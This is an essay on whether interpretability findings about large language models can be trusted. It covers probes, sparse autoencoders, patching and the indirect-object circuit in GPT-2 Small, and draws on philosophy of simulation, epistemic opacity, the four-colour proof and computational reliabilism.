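# Trusting interpretability findings about AI models that no human can fully survey

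## Large models, interpretability findings, and two kinds of check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with judging models by their outputs alone, and give its aim as explaining what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour. Safety is a major reason for this work. A model can pass every test its developers give it by using a method that fails in other situations, and tests of behaviour alone do not reveal the method.

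An interpretability study produces a finding, which is a claim about the internals of one AI model, the target model. Researchers reach the finding with a tool, which is any method that turns the model's internal numbers into a result a person can read. A finding might be that the model represents at some layer whether a statement is true, or that a few of its components copy a name from the start of a sentence to the end. Someone who did not do the research, such as an auditor, then has to decide whether to believe the finding.

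### Weights, activations and scale

A language model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers choose this procedure and the layout of the calculation, but nobody chooses the individual weights, so there is no design document that explains what the parts of a trained model are for.

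After training, the weights stay fixed. To process an input, the model runs a forward pass. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, sends the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, are new for each input.

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. One part of the layer, a set of attention heads, moves information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can fetch information from the second word. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. The stream at any depth equals the initial list plus everything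 the heads and MLPs have added so far, which makes it much easier for researchers to study what a single head contributed.

Large models have too many weights for a person to read directly. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million, and reading them at one a second, day and night, would take nearly four years. At that rate, reading a model with a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years. The reader would also learn little, because a weight's effect depends on the activation it multiplies and on what later layers do with the product.

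### What the tools take in and put out

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a label from the target model's activations. They record the activations at one place in the model over many inputs and label each input, for example by whether a sentence is in the past tense. After training the probe on these pairs, they report how accurately it predicts the labels of new inputs. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to earlier experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

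Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty. Single neurons, the individual units of an MLP, often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons tells a person little. Many researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a direction in activation space, which is to say a particular pattern across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to recover such directions. In training it takes in the target model's activations at one place, over a large body of text, and learns a dictionary of directions, or features, usually several times longer than the list of activations it started from. It can then rewrite any list of activations *h* as a sum of a few features with strengths *z*. Training the standard version minimises

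‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises bad rebuilding, the second penalises the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets the balance between them. What comes out for a given input is a short list of active features. They arrive without names. A person, or another AI model, looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, and that label is as much a part of the finding as the numbers are.

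Probes and sparse autoencoders observe a forward pass, whereas ablation and patching alter it. Ablation removes a component's activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over some set of texts. Patching replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a different input. The rest of the calculation then proceeds as usual. The researcher supplies an input, a component, a replacement value and a score *M* for the output, for instance how far the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, and gets back a single number:

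effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the replacement)

A large effect shows that the component matters to the behaviour on that input. It doesn't show what the component does because, as Hu and colleagues argue, several different explanations can fit the same effect.

Circuit discovery combines many such interventions to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that carries out a particular behaviour. It uses the model, a set of inputs that call for the behaviour, and a score to produce a wiring diagram. Barez and colleagues describe several methods. ACDC, an automated method, works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding each one whose effect falls below a threshold that the researcher picks. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all connections together from two forward passes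 and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to trace errors back through the layers). In newer work, researchers often draw the diagram for a single prompt, with features in place of whole MLPs. They do this inside a surrogate model, a more readable network that approximates the target model. The resulting diagram is easier to read, but it describes the surrogate, and it applies to the target model only to the extent that the two agree.

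### A circuit for finding the right name

One of the best-known circuits performs a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences to complete, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because she receives the drink. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

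The task can be done in three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 Small does something close to this, and that 26 of its 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12 heads each) do most of the computation.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" changed. A few heads in the last layers had unusually large effects. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and for still earlier heads that influenced them in turn. At each stage they examined which words a head attended to, ran further experiments on what it wrote, and named the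 group after the job it seemed to do.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto "went", the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
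| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when a researcher knocks out the name movers |

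The evidence is stronger for some rows of this table than for others. Wang and colleagues had direct evidence that the name movers copy names in general, but for lack of time they omitted several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. Their explanation for the negative heads, that these help the model hedge and so avoid mistakes that training penalizes heavily, is only a guess. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers. The account also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first is disabled. The finding therefore combines claims about which heads matter, what each group does and how the groups connect, and a reader could reasonably believe some of these and doubt others. Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole, with mixed results.

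Research has largely moved on from GPT-2 Small to bigger models, some with a trillion weights and about eight thousand times its size, and to finer parts than attention heads. The circuit is still a useful example because other researchers have returned to it so often. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) was still using the task four years later, to look for signs of failure in the model's sparse features. In that paper GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of the sentences right, probably lower than 99.3% because the measure is stricter than checking which of two names scores higher. The example is now so familiar that OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in order in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though the answer credits the discovery to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research.

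### Verification and validation in computer simulation

Since shortly after the Second World War, when meteorologists and nuclear physicists took up computer simulation, scientists have relied on calculations too long for anyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. For example, physicists have equations for how air moves, but nobody can solve them exactly for a real storm. A program therefore divides the atmosphere into a grid and time into short steps, and calculates the wind and pressure in each cell from the values one step earlier.

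Such a forecast can fail because the program solves the equations badly, through a bug or a grid that is too coarse, or because the equations describe the storm poorly. Engineers check for these two faults separately. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines verification as assessing how close the numerical solution is to the exact solution of the mathematical model, and validation as assessing the result against experimental measurements of the real system.

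Verification has two parts. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification checks that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution. Engineers can compare the two directly in the few simple cases where the true solution is known. In other cases, they make the grid progressively finer and check whether the output converges, and how fast. For validation, they compare the output with observations. Where observations of the whole system are scarce, they may test part of the simulation against experiments on that part.

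Validation always depends on the intended use. ASME asks whether the result is accurate enough for that use, and what follows if it is wrong. A simulation accurate enough to show that a storm will turn north may not be accurate enough to estimate the load on a particular bridge. Engineers take this seriously partly because of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which the module lists among failures due to erroneous modelling. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), whose first version took account of the Columbia investigation, rates a simulation's verification and validation separately, so that a low rating on either remains visible.

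### The same checks applied to interpretability

In interpretability, the target model is already a computation. It corresponds to the storm, and the proposed explanation corresponds to the equations. Researchers increasingly treat explanations as hypotheses that might be false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats validating descriptions as a separate step in reverse engineering a network, and calls for methods of validation that do not depend on the researcher's intuition. Hu and colleagues treat even the choice of unit (neuron, feature, head or circuit) as a hypothesis.

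| | Computer simulation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Part of the world, such as a storm | A computation: the target model |
| Model of the target | A set of equations | The proposed explanation, such as the 26-head circuit |
| Means of calculation | A program that solves the equations approximately | A tool, such as a probe or patching code |
| Verification | Does the program solve the equations accurately? | Does the tool correctly compute what its definition says? |
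| Validation | Do the results match the world closely enough for the intended use? | Does the finding match the target model closely enough for the intended use? |

A bug that makes the patching code replace the activations of the wrong head is a failure of verification. Even if the code is correct, the heads labeled "duplicate-token" might actually respond to something else that tends to accompany duplicates in the 15 templates. This would be a failure of validation, which debugging can't reveal because the error is in the interpretation and not the code.

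Interpretability researchers have an advantage over people who use simulations in how much they can observe. People often simulate a system because observations of it are scarce, whereas a researcher with access to the target model can record every weight and activation, repeat a run and change any component at will. But many simulations, as the philosopher Eric Winsberg observes, start from accepted scientific theory, which lends its own support to their results. There is no comparable theory of what parts a trained network must contain, so the 26-head circuit has no such support.

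Winsberg also doubts that verification and validation can be cleanly separated. Simulation scientists often choose equations that compromise between what they believe about the world and what a computer can handle, and sometimes they choose them so that errors cancel. Sparse autoencoders involve a similar compromise. Researchers want few features to be active at once, but a count of active features gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so the standard version penalises their total strength instead. This penalty can make features register as weaker than they are, so the tool's numbers can be wrong even when it computes exactly what it was defined to compute.

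Trust in a finding therefore depends mostly on validation, but the most direct form of validation is not available. Nobody can check the 26-head circuit by reading the weights of GPT-2 Small, and such a check is hopeless for a model thousands of times larger. What else could justify believing such a finding?

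## What it means that no human can survey a model

People who run large simulations cannot check them step by step either, and philosophers have argued since the 2000s about what follows from that. Most start from two definitions in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Both concern a process, such as one run of a program, and an agent X who wants to learn something from it.

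- The process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time *t* if and only if, at *t*, there is some epistemically relevant element of it that X does not know.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements.

Essential opacity is the kind that no amount of study removes, unlike the opacity of a colleague's code to a programmer who hasn't read it yet. Humphreys holds that most computational science is essentially opaque to people because it has too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to reproduce. Scientists had long divided up work that none of them understood as a whole, but he thinks computation is opaque for a different reason. It lets scientists automate the path from a theory to its application so thoroughly that parts of it become inaccessible to people, which nobody could do before the 1940s.

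Humphreys calls the resulting problem of how human beings can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities the "anthropocentric predicament". He also makes the bolder claim that computers are now better epistemic authorities than people in a growing number of fields, but an auditor can reject it and still face the predicament.

Humphreys's definitions leave open what it takes to "know" an element and which elements count as relevant. He says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may consider a step essential while another finds it too trivial to mention.

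### Access without survey

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) made the definitions more precise by treating the process as a justification, meaning an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. The relevant elements are the steps of the argument, and an agent can fail to know them in two ways. She may lack access to them, perhaps because the computer discards its intermediate results faster than she can read them. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, which means checking each one against the rules. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time, with limits that depend on the agent's own capacities.

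What counts as a single step also depends on the agent. Durán and Formanek imagine a programmer who knows her computer's circuits and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". She can justify every step of the run, and she may treat a familiar circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, as a single step.

The paper's reworded definition of opacity needs a charitable reading. Its discussion makes clear that a process is opaque if the agent cannot survey its steps, but the definition also requires that the agent lack access to them. Taken literally, that would make any process with complete public records transparent, even if no one could survey them.

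Publishing a model's weights gives people full access to it but doesn't make it small enough for a human to survey. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small and store every activation it computes. But the model performs about 1.2 billion multiplications on the 14 tokens of the sentence about Mary and John, and checking them at one per second would take nearly 40 years. An outside auditor of a closed model has the additional problem of limited access.

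Whether people can survey a model depends on how much time they have as well as how much there is to survey. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity from the position of someone responsible for a decision who needs an answer in time to make it. Neither the users of a language model nor its engineers can survey the steps behind an output as it appears, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards. He compares this with air crashes, where investigators work backwards from flight recorders and wreckage to a cause. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be unable to tell which internal states produced the unexpected output.

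### Whether engineering is to blame

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, attributes the opacity of simulations to their builders' failure to follow good software practice, rather than to size. He agrees that nobody can follow every path through a large program, but says that nobody needs to if its designers have divided it into components with clean boundaries, since people can then find and correct errors one component at a time. In his view, software becomes opaque through kludges, botched pieces of code that work for reasons nobody quite understands. He cites a study of one large, long-lived system in which defects spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release.

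Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering creates opacity too, because a good component is designed to hide its inner details from the programmers who use it. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Newman's point, because somebody can look up those hidden details when something goes wrong.

There is often no record of what each part of a trained network does, and ordinary training does not reward keeping each function in one place. In the circuit for finding the right name, for example, backup heads take over if a researcher disables the name movers. By Newman's standards this is terrible architecture, though no programmer took a shortcut to produce it. So even if he is right that opacity comes from bad structure, his remedy can't be applied to a model that already exists. It can be applied to the tools for studying the model, because people write the code for patching and probing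 and can write it in parts that others can check.

Boge and Grünke argue in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* that simulations and deep learning are opaque for different reasons. Their example of a simulation is the software that physicists at CERN use to predict what the ATLAS detector will record. Roughly a million lines of code can affect one result, many people wrote them, and the documentation is uneven. The simulation is opaque because it is complex, and hard work reduces this kind of opacity. Each part of the code derives from a model in physics, and the physicists test the parts separately and together to check whether they work as intended.

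Deep learning adds opacity through its training method. Training adjusts the weights without engineers intervening, and the finished weights contain no record of the steps. Nor can anyone test the weights against what a programmer intended, as the ATLAS physicists test their code. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* makes a related distinction between the algorithm that guides the learning and the algorithm that the system learns. Interpretability researchers are looking for the learned algorithm, since engineers wrote the other one and know it in full.

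Boge and Grünke use Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can carry out any calculation, to ask whether these limits apply only to humans. The demon could follow every step of the ATLAS simulation, and it could retrace a network's training if it had the data and the starting weights. Both kinds of opacity therefore depend on the agent. Boge and Grünke suspect that a further kind would hold for any agent. A network may learn to separate two types of particle collision without giving physicists any account of the physics behind the difference, and they know of no algorithm that leads from the network's output to such an account. They speculate that even the demon might be unable to produce one.

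Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not come from the limits of the agent trying to understand the system, and that improving the agent would not reduce it. Lost training records are a plausible example. If a developer has not kept the starting weights and the order of the training data, probably no intellect could work out from the finished model which path led to it. More auditors, or cleverer ones, would therefore help with some questions but not others. Supporting a claim about how a circuit formed requires copies of the model saved during training, and someone has to decide to keep them before the question comes up.

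### Opacity by degrees

So far a process has been either opaque or not. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, with a lower limit that the agent's nature sets, and that scientists can often bring it down. His example is a pendulum of length *L* that makes an angle θ with the vertical. Its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Standard methods don't solve this equation, so a computer has to work out the motion numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Put θ in its place and the equation has a solution that a student can check on paper:

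θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*)

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. A physicist's knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one. San Pedro raises a doubt about his own example, which is that the opacity may only have moved, out of the computer and into the expert's judgement that the substitution is safe.

With a pendulum, that judgement is easy to check. At 10 degrees θ is about 0.5% larger than sin θ, and at 60 degrees it is 21% larger, so anyone can see where the shortcut stops working. Interpretability researchers also give up some accuracy for something a person can follow when they study a surrogate model in place of the target model, or describe 26 heads and leave out the rest. But they have no formula for the error, and must measure it on whatever inputs they think to try. San Pedro's account therefore describes the aim of interpretability quite well,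 but his doubt about moving the opacity elsewhere is more serious there than for his pendulum.

### Checking every step and still not knowing why

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that focusing on the number of steps misses part of the problem. He presents Humphreys with a dilemma. If the steps are large, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere at each of a few times, they are clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them all by reading the output. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma because nobody can check the whole calculation by hand, however it is divided into steps. Beisbart objects that their version only restates the problem of verification, which engineers already knew they had.

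Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation. She knows that some variable rose above 1 at a certain moment and that the arithmetic was correct, but she may not see which earlier values were responsible or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart concludes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is useful because an auditor is much more likely to ask why an output arose than whether the computer's arithmetic was right.

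Under this definition, a trained network differs greatly from a simulation. Beisbart separates three levels at which one could explain an outcome, which are the hardware, the computations, and the model that the computations represent. Humans can't explain the outcome at the two lower levels, but they often can at the top one. For example, one run of HadCM3, a British climate model, predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know the starting conditions and the equations, and can make a good case that the program solves those equations accurately, so they know in outline why the run produced that figure. They find it hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

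A language model has hardware and computations, but nobody wrote down the top level of description. Researchers try to supply it afterwards with findings such as the 26-head circuit. The missing level makes a trained network more opaque than a simulation in the respect that matters most to Beisbart. The network may be less opaque in another respect, because it can be rerun with changes much faster. Scientists can also learn what would have happened by rerunning a simulation with a change, but Beisbart does not think this makes the simulation transparent, partly because of the computing time required. He cites about four hours of processor time for one simulated month in a low-resolution version of HadCM3. GPT-2 Small finishes a patched run in a fraction of a second, so researchers can do millions of them.

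### The four-colour theorem

The proof of the four-colour theorem is an unusually clear example of a justification that no human can survey. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They assembled a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of regions, and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, which means that a smallest counterexample could not contain it, so no counterexample exists. The list had more than a thousand configurations, and they needed a computer to show that all of them were reducible.

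In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. On the traditional view, a proof is surveyable, so mathematicians can check it definitively by hand. Nobody could do that with this proof. Mathematicians believed a crucial part of it based on a computer's output, and they trusted the computer from experience, as they would a laboratory instrument. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute came to involve the distinction between proofs and experiments.

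Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations with a computer's help. Tyler Burge defended the proof because the program automated a human form of mathematical reasoning. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, but argue that the opacity of modern neural networks prevents people from gaining mathematical knowledge from them in the same way. They think a proof-checker that automates human reasoning can make up for this. By that standard, code that patches one attention head is like Appel and Haken's program because it carries out a procedure a person specified, but a sparse autoencoder is not, because its dictionary of features comes from training.

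Even if Teller and Burge are right, something was lost in 1976. When people can survey a proof, any competent reader can check it for mistakes and may also learn why the theorem is true. Readers of Appel and Haken had to trust a program and a machine for the longest part of the proof, and came away with little idea of why four colours should be enough. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, gave a simpler proof, though it still used a computer. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, then formalised a version based largely on theirs and used a program called Coq to check all of it, which left little room for a mistake. Mathematicians still wanted an explanation, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how they can remain dissatisfied with a correct proof that gives no deeper insight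 into why its result holds.

In the part of the 1976 proof done by hand, Appel and Haken used 487 rules to show that their list of configurations was complete. Most of the proof is an argument that these rules are correct. According to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody had ever fully and independently checked that argument. So people may have examined the human part less thoroughly than the computer part, which had worried philosophers. The fact that people can check something isn't evidence that anyone has. This also applies to small interpretability studies, where the code and the model are public and a reader may wrongly assume that somebody else has checked them.

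### The sceptical argument

If survey is what justifies belief in a computation, interpretability is in serious trouble. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a computation only if somebody can survey every step of its justification.
2. The justification of an interpretability finding includes the calculations of the target model and, often, those of a trained tool.
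3. No person or group can survey those calculations.
4. Therefore nobody is justified in believing any interpretability finding.

Durán and Formanek state a challenge of this kind for simulations and compare it with the older problem of how mathematicians can know anything about all natural numbers when nobody can inspect every one. Mathematicians use methods such as induction, proving a statement for the first number and then proving that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next, though a sceptic can still ask what justifies induction. Researchers can't generalize this way about a trained network, because nothing guarantees that what holds for one attention head or one sentence also holds for another.

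The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 3 seems true for large models. Newman would deny it for well-built software, which a trained network is not.

Premise 1 is much less secure. If it were true, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast or the four-colour theorem, since the Coq run that checks the theorem's proof is also too long for a person to survey. Most people will take this as a sign that the premise demands too much, though a stubborn sceptic can accept these consequences, so they don't refute it. Whoever rejects the premise has to explain what justifies belief without a survey, and Durán and Formanek's answer is the reliability of the process.

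Premise 2 is also wrong in a way particular to interpretability. In a weather simulation, the long calculation from the equations to the forecast is the argument for the forecast, so a wrong step breaks the argument. A target model's forward pass has a different role. Suppose a researcher claims that replacing the output of a certain head reduces the model's preference for "Mary" on a given set of sentences. The billion or so multiplications behind each output are the events the claim is about, not premises of it, and this would be true even if the model's own reasoning were terrible. The researcher therefore does not have to survey them, just as a doctor does not have to survey the chemistry of the heart to count a pulse.

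### Which steps a claim depends on

In that case, the researcher only has to check a few things, namely that the code replaced the activation of the right head, that the score measures the preference, and that the sentences are the ones described. She also relies on the hardware and standard software, as anyone who uses a laboratory instrument relies on it. She can therefore answer some questions about a forward pass even if it is too opaque for her to answer others.

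Boge and Grünke propose that information about a process is relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the output for some purpose or gives insight into how the output came about. They describe an experiment in which the physicist Spencer Chang and colleagues investigated which physical quantities allowed a network to tell simulated collisions containing a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. The physicists reweighted the data so that one quantity, a mass reconstructed from the collision's products, no longer differed between the two groups. The network then did no better than guessing. For a second version of the particle, it stayed somewhat better than guessing until they also removed information about angles. The physicists learned this without tracing any of the network's weights, but they had known in advance which quantities to try, and they did not learn how the network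 combined the numbers.

Creel reaches a similar position by considering what working scientists need. She distinguishes between knowing what algorithm a system follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run on particular data. People can know one of these without the others, and she recommends aiming for the one that the task requires. GPT-2 Small's code is public and researchers can record any run in full, but they don't know the algorithm it learned. They can still settle many questions about particular runs.

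Beisbart worries about making opacity relative in this way. If relevance depends on what an agent cares about, a process becomes transparent to anyone who stops caring about its details. This is a good reason not to tie relevance to the person, but it doesn't count against tying it to the claim. Once someone has stated a claim, they can't choose which steps it rests on. An auditor who cares only about a study's headline finding still needs all the evidence that finding depends on.

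A rough claim about a model can be harder to check than a detailed one. A researcher can test the claim "This head attends to the second name in sentences built from these 15 templates" in an afternoon. "Nothing in this model represents whether it is being tested" is harder to check because it covers every component and every possible input, and researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places or used the wrong tool. Claims about safety are often this sweeping, so the impossibility of surveying the whole model remains an obstacle to checking them.

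## Whether belief can be justified without surveying the model

People have many justified beliefs without being able to survey how they reached them. An expert bird-watcher who sees a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch knows at once what it is, but she can't describe how her brain matched the sight to her memory of the species. A novice beside her who guesses the same name is also right, but his belief isn't justified. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, take this example from the philosopher Richard Feldman and argue that people who rely on machine learning implicitly reason in a similar way, believing the output because the method is usually right, even though they can't explain it.

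The theory behind this is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest version, as given in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026), a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones across some relevant range of situations. Goldman didn't say how high the ratio must be, because the everyday idea of justification is vague too. Eyesight and careful reasoning count as reliable, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. A reliable process can still go wrong occasionally, so a justified belief may be false.

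Durán and Formanek adapt the theory to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. Their formula is:

If S believes *p* at time *t* as a result of *m*, then S is justified in believing *p* at *t*.

Here S is a person, *p* is a statement about a simulation's results and *m* is a reliable simulation. The statement can be as narrow as "the Arctic warms in this run" or as broad as "these results are accurate enough for their intended use". For an interpretability finding, *m* has to include the tool, the researcher's choice of inputs and how she labelled the tool's output, because the finding depends on all three.

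The formula doesn't require S to know that *m* is reliable, and many philosophers think this makes justification too easy to get. Laurence BonJour's counterexample is Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman believes, on a hunch, that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe it. Goldman replied that Norman has evidence that he lacks the power, since he would have noticed signs of it by now if he had it. Beddor finds this reply attractive and tests it on a clairvoyant baby, who has had no time to notice such signs and whose hunches seem less objectionable.

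An auditor who accepts a finding from a tool that happens to be reliable is in much the same position as Norman. She may be in a worse one, because she can easily learn that such tools have misled people, for example when a probe detects information that the target model never uses. Durán and Formanek accept that a person can gain knowledge by relying on a reliable computation, but they avoid this problem by requiring anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. They add this requirement, which Goldman's theory lacks, because otherwise they could not explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their simulations.

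### Four sources of reliability

The reasons come from four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expertise because these methods rest on mathematics, but don't offer a way to measure how much each source contributes.

In robustness analysis, researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the country into cells and moved groups of people between them. Both started from the same conditions and predicted close to the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the model with cells predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be infected,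 because it assumed that people within a cell mix evenly. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the predicted timing. I think it gives some reason, but two models can share a mistake, and a wrong starting condition would have thrown off both predictions.

A history of implementations is a record of what has worked. Engineers simulating a communications network might try a ring layout and a star layout, keep the one that performs better, and remember the result for the next project. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within the range they would expect. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak on its own, since one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic, but they think climate scientists have to rely on it more than on validation because they have so little data to validate against.

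Each source needs support in turn. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, starts with two groups of households scattered at random, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. If the program's random-number generator is faulty, the final pattern may come from the generator rather than the moves. Someone who trusts the simulation therefore needs a reason to trust the generator, and Durán and Formanek ask for a chain of such reasons.

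### The face classifier

Durán's preprint *Beyond transparency* (2025) extended computational reliabilism to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types of reliability indicator. The final version (2026) widens the definition from a reliable algorithm to a reliable algorithmic system, which includes the people and practices around the code. Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions.

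The network had an area under the curve of 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of ranking a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán mistakenly describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48%. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

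| Type of indicator | Face classifier | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as accuracy, testing and data handling | High accuracy, which vanished with random labels | How well it rebuilds activations, and whether a second training run gives similar features |
| Scientific practice, meaning expert knowledge and links to established theory | None: the network has two labels and no connection to research on crime | Little beyond the assumption that models store concepts as directions |
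| Social construction of reliability, through debate, replication and acceptance or rejection | Critics disputed the work, and Wu and Zhang replied in 2017 | Whether other teams reproduce the features and agree on the labels |

Durán concludes that this network's output cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is. He adds that looking inside it would not help, because justifying an output by pointing to the functions that computed it is circular. The example doesn't fit this argument very well, because Wu and Zhang relied on an accuracy score, which comes from comparing outputs with labels and doesn't require looking inside the network. Still, Durán's conclusion holds for a simpler reason. A complete account of how the network gets from a photo to "criminal" would explain the label, but it would not show that the person had committed a crime.

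However, looking inside a model can give people a reason to disbelieve its output. Durán mentions a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. The models learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at low risk. The records were accurate, but asthma patients did well because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A doctor who followed the prediction and sent them home would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was a set of readable rules.

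### A look inside is the output of a tool

An interpretability finding describes how a model reaches its output, not whether the output is correct, so Durán's objection doesn't apply to it directly. His definition of justification through transparency is more relevant, because it requires that someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at its output, and that the believer has reasons to think this account is right. For a large model, researchers get the account from a tool, not by inspecting the weights themselves, so the reasons for believing it must include evidence that the tool is reliable. Transparency in interpretability therefore depends on reliability and can't replace it.

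Durán's own example of transparency is LIME, a widely used explanation method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case. If a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might highlight sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The highlights are LIME's output, and they could be wrong even if the diagnosis is right.

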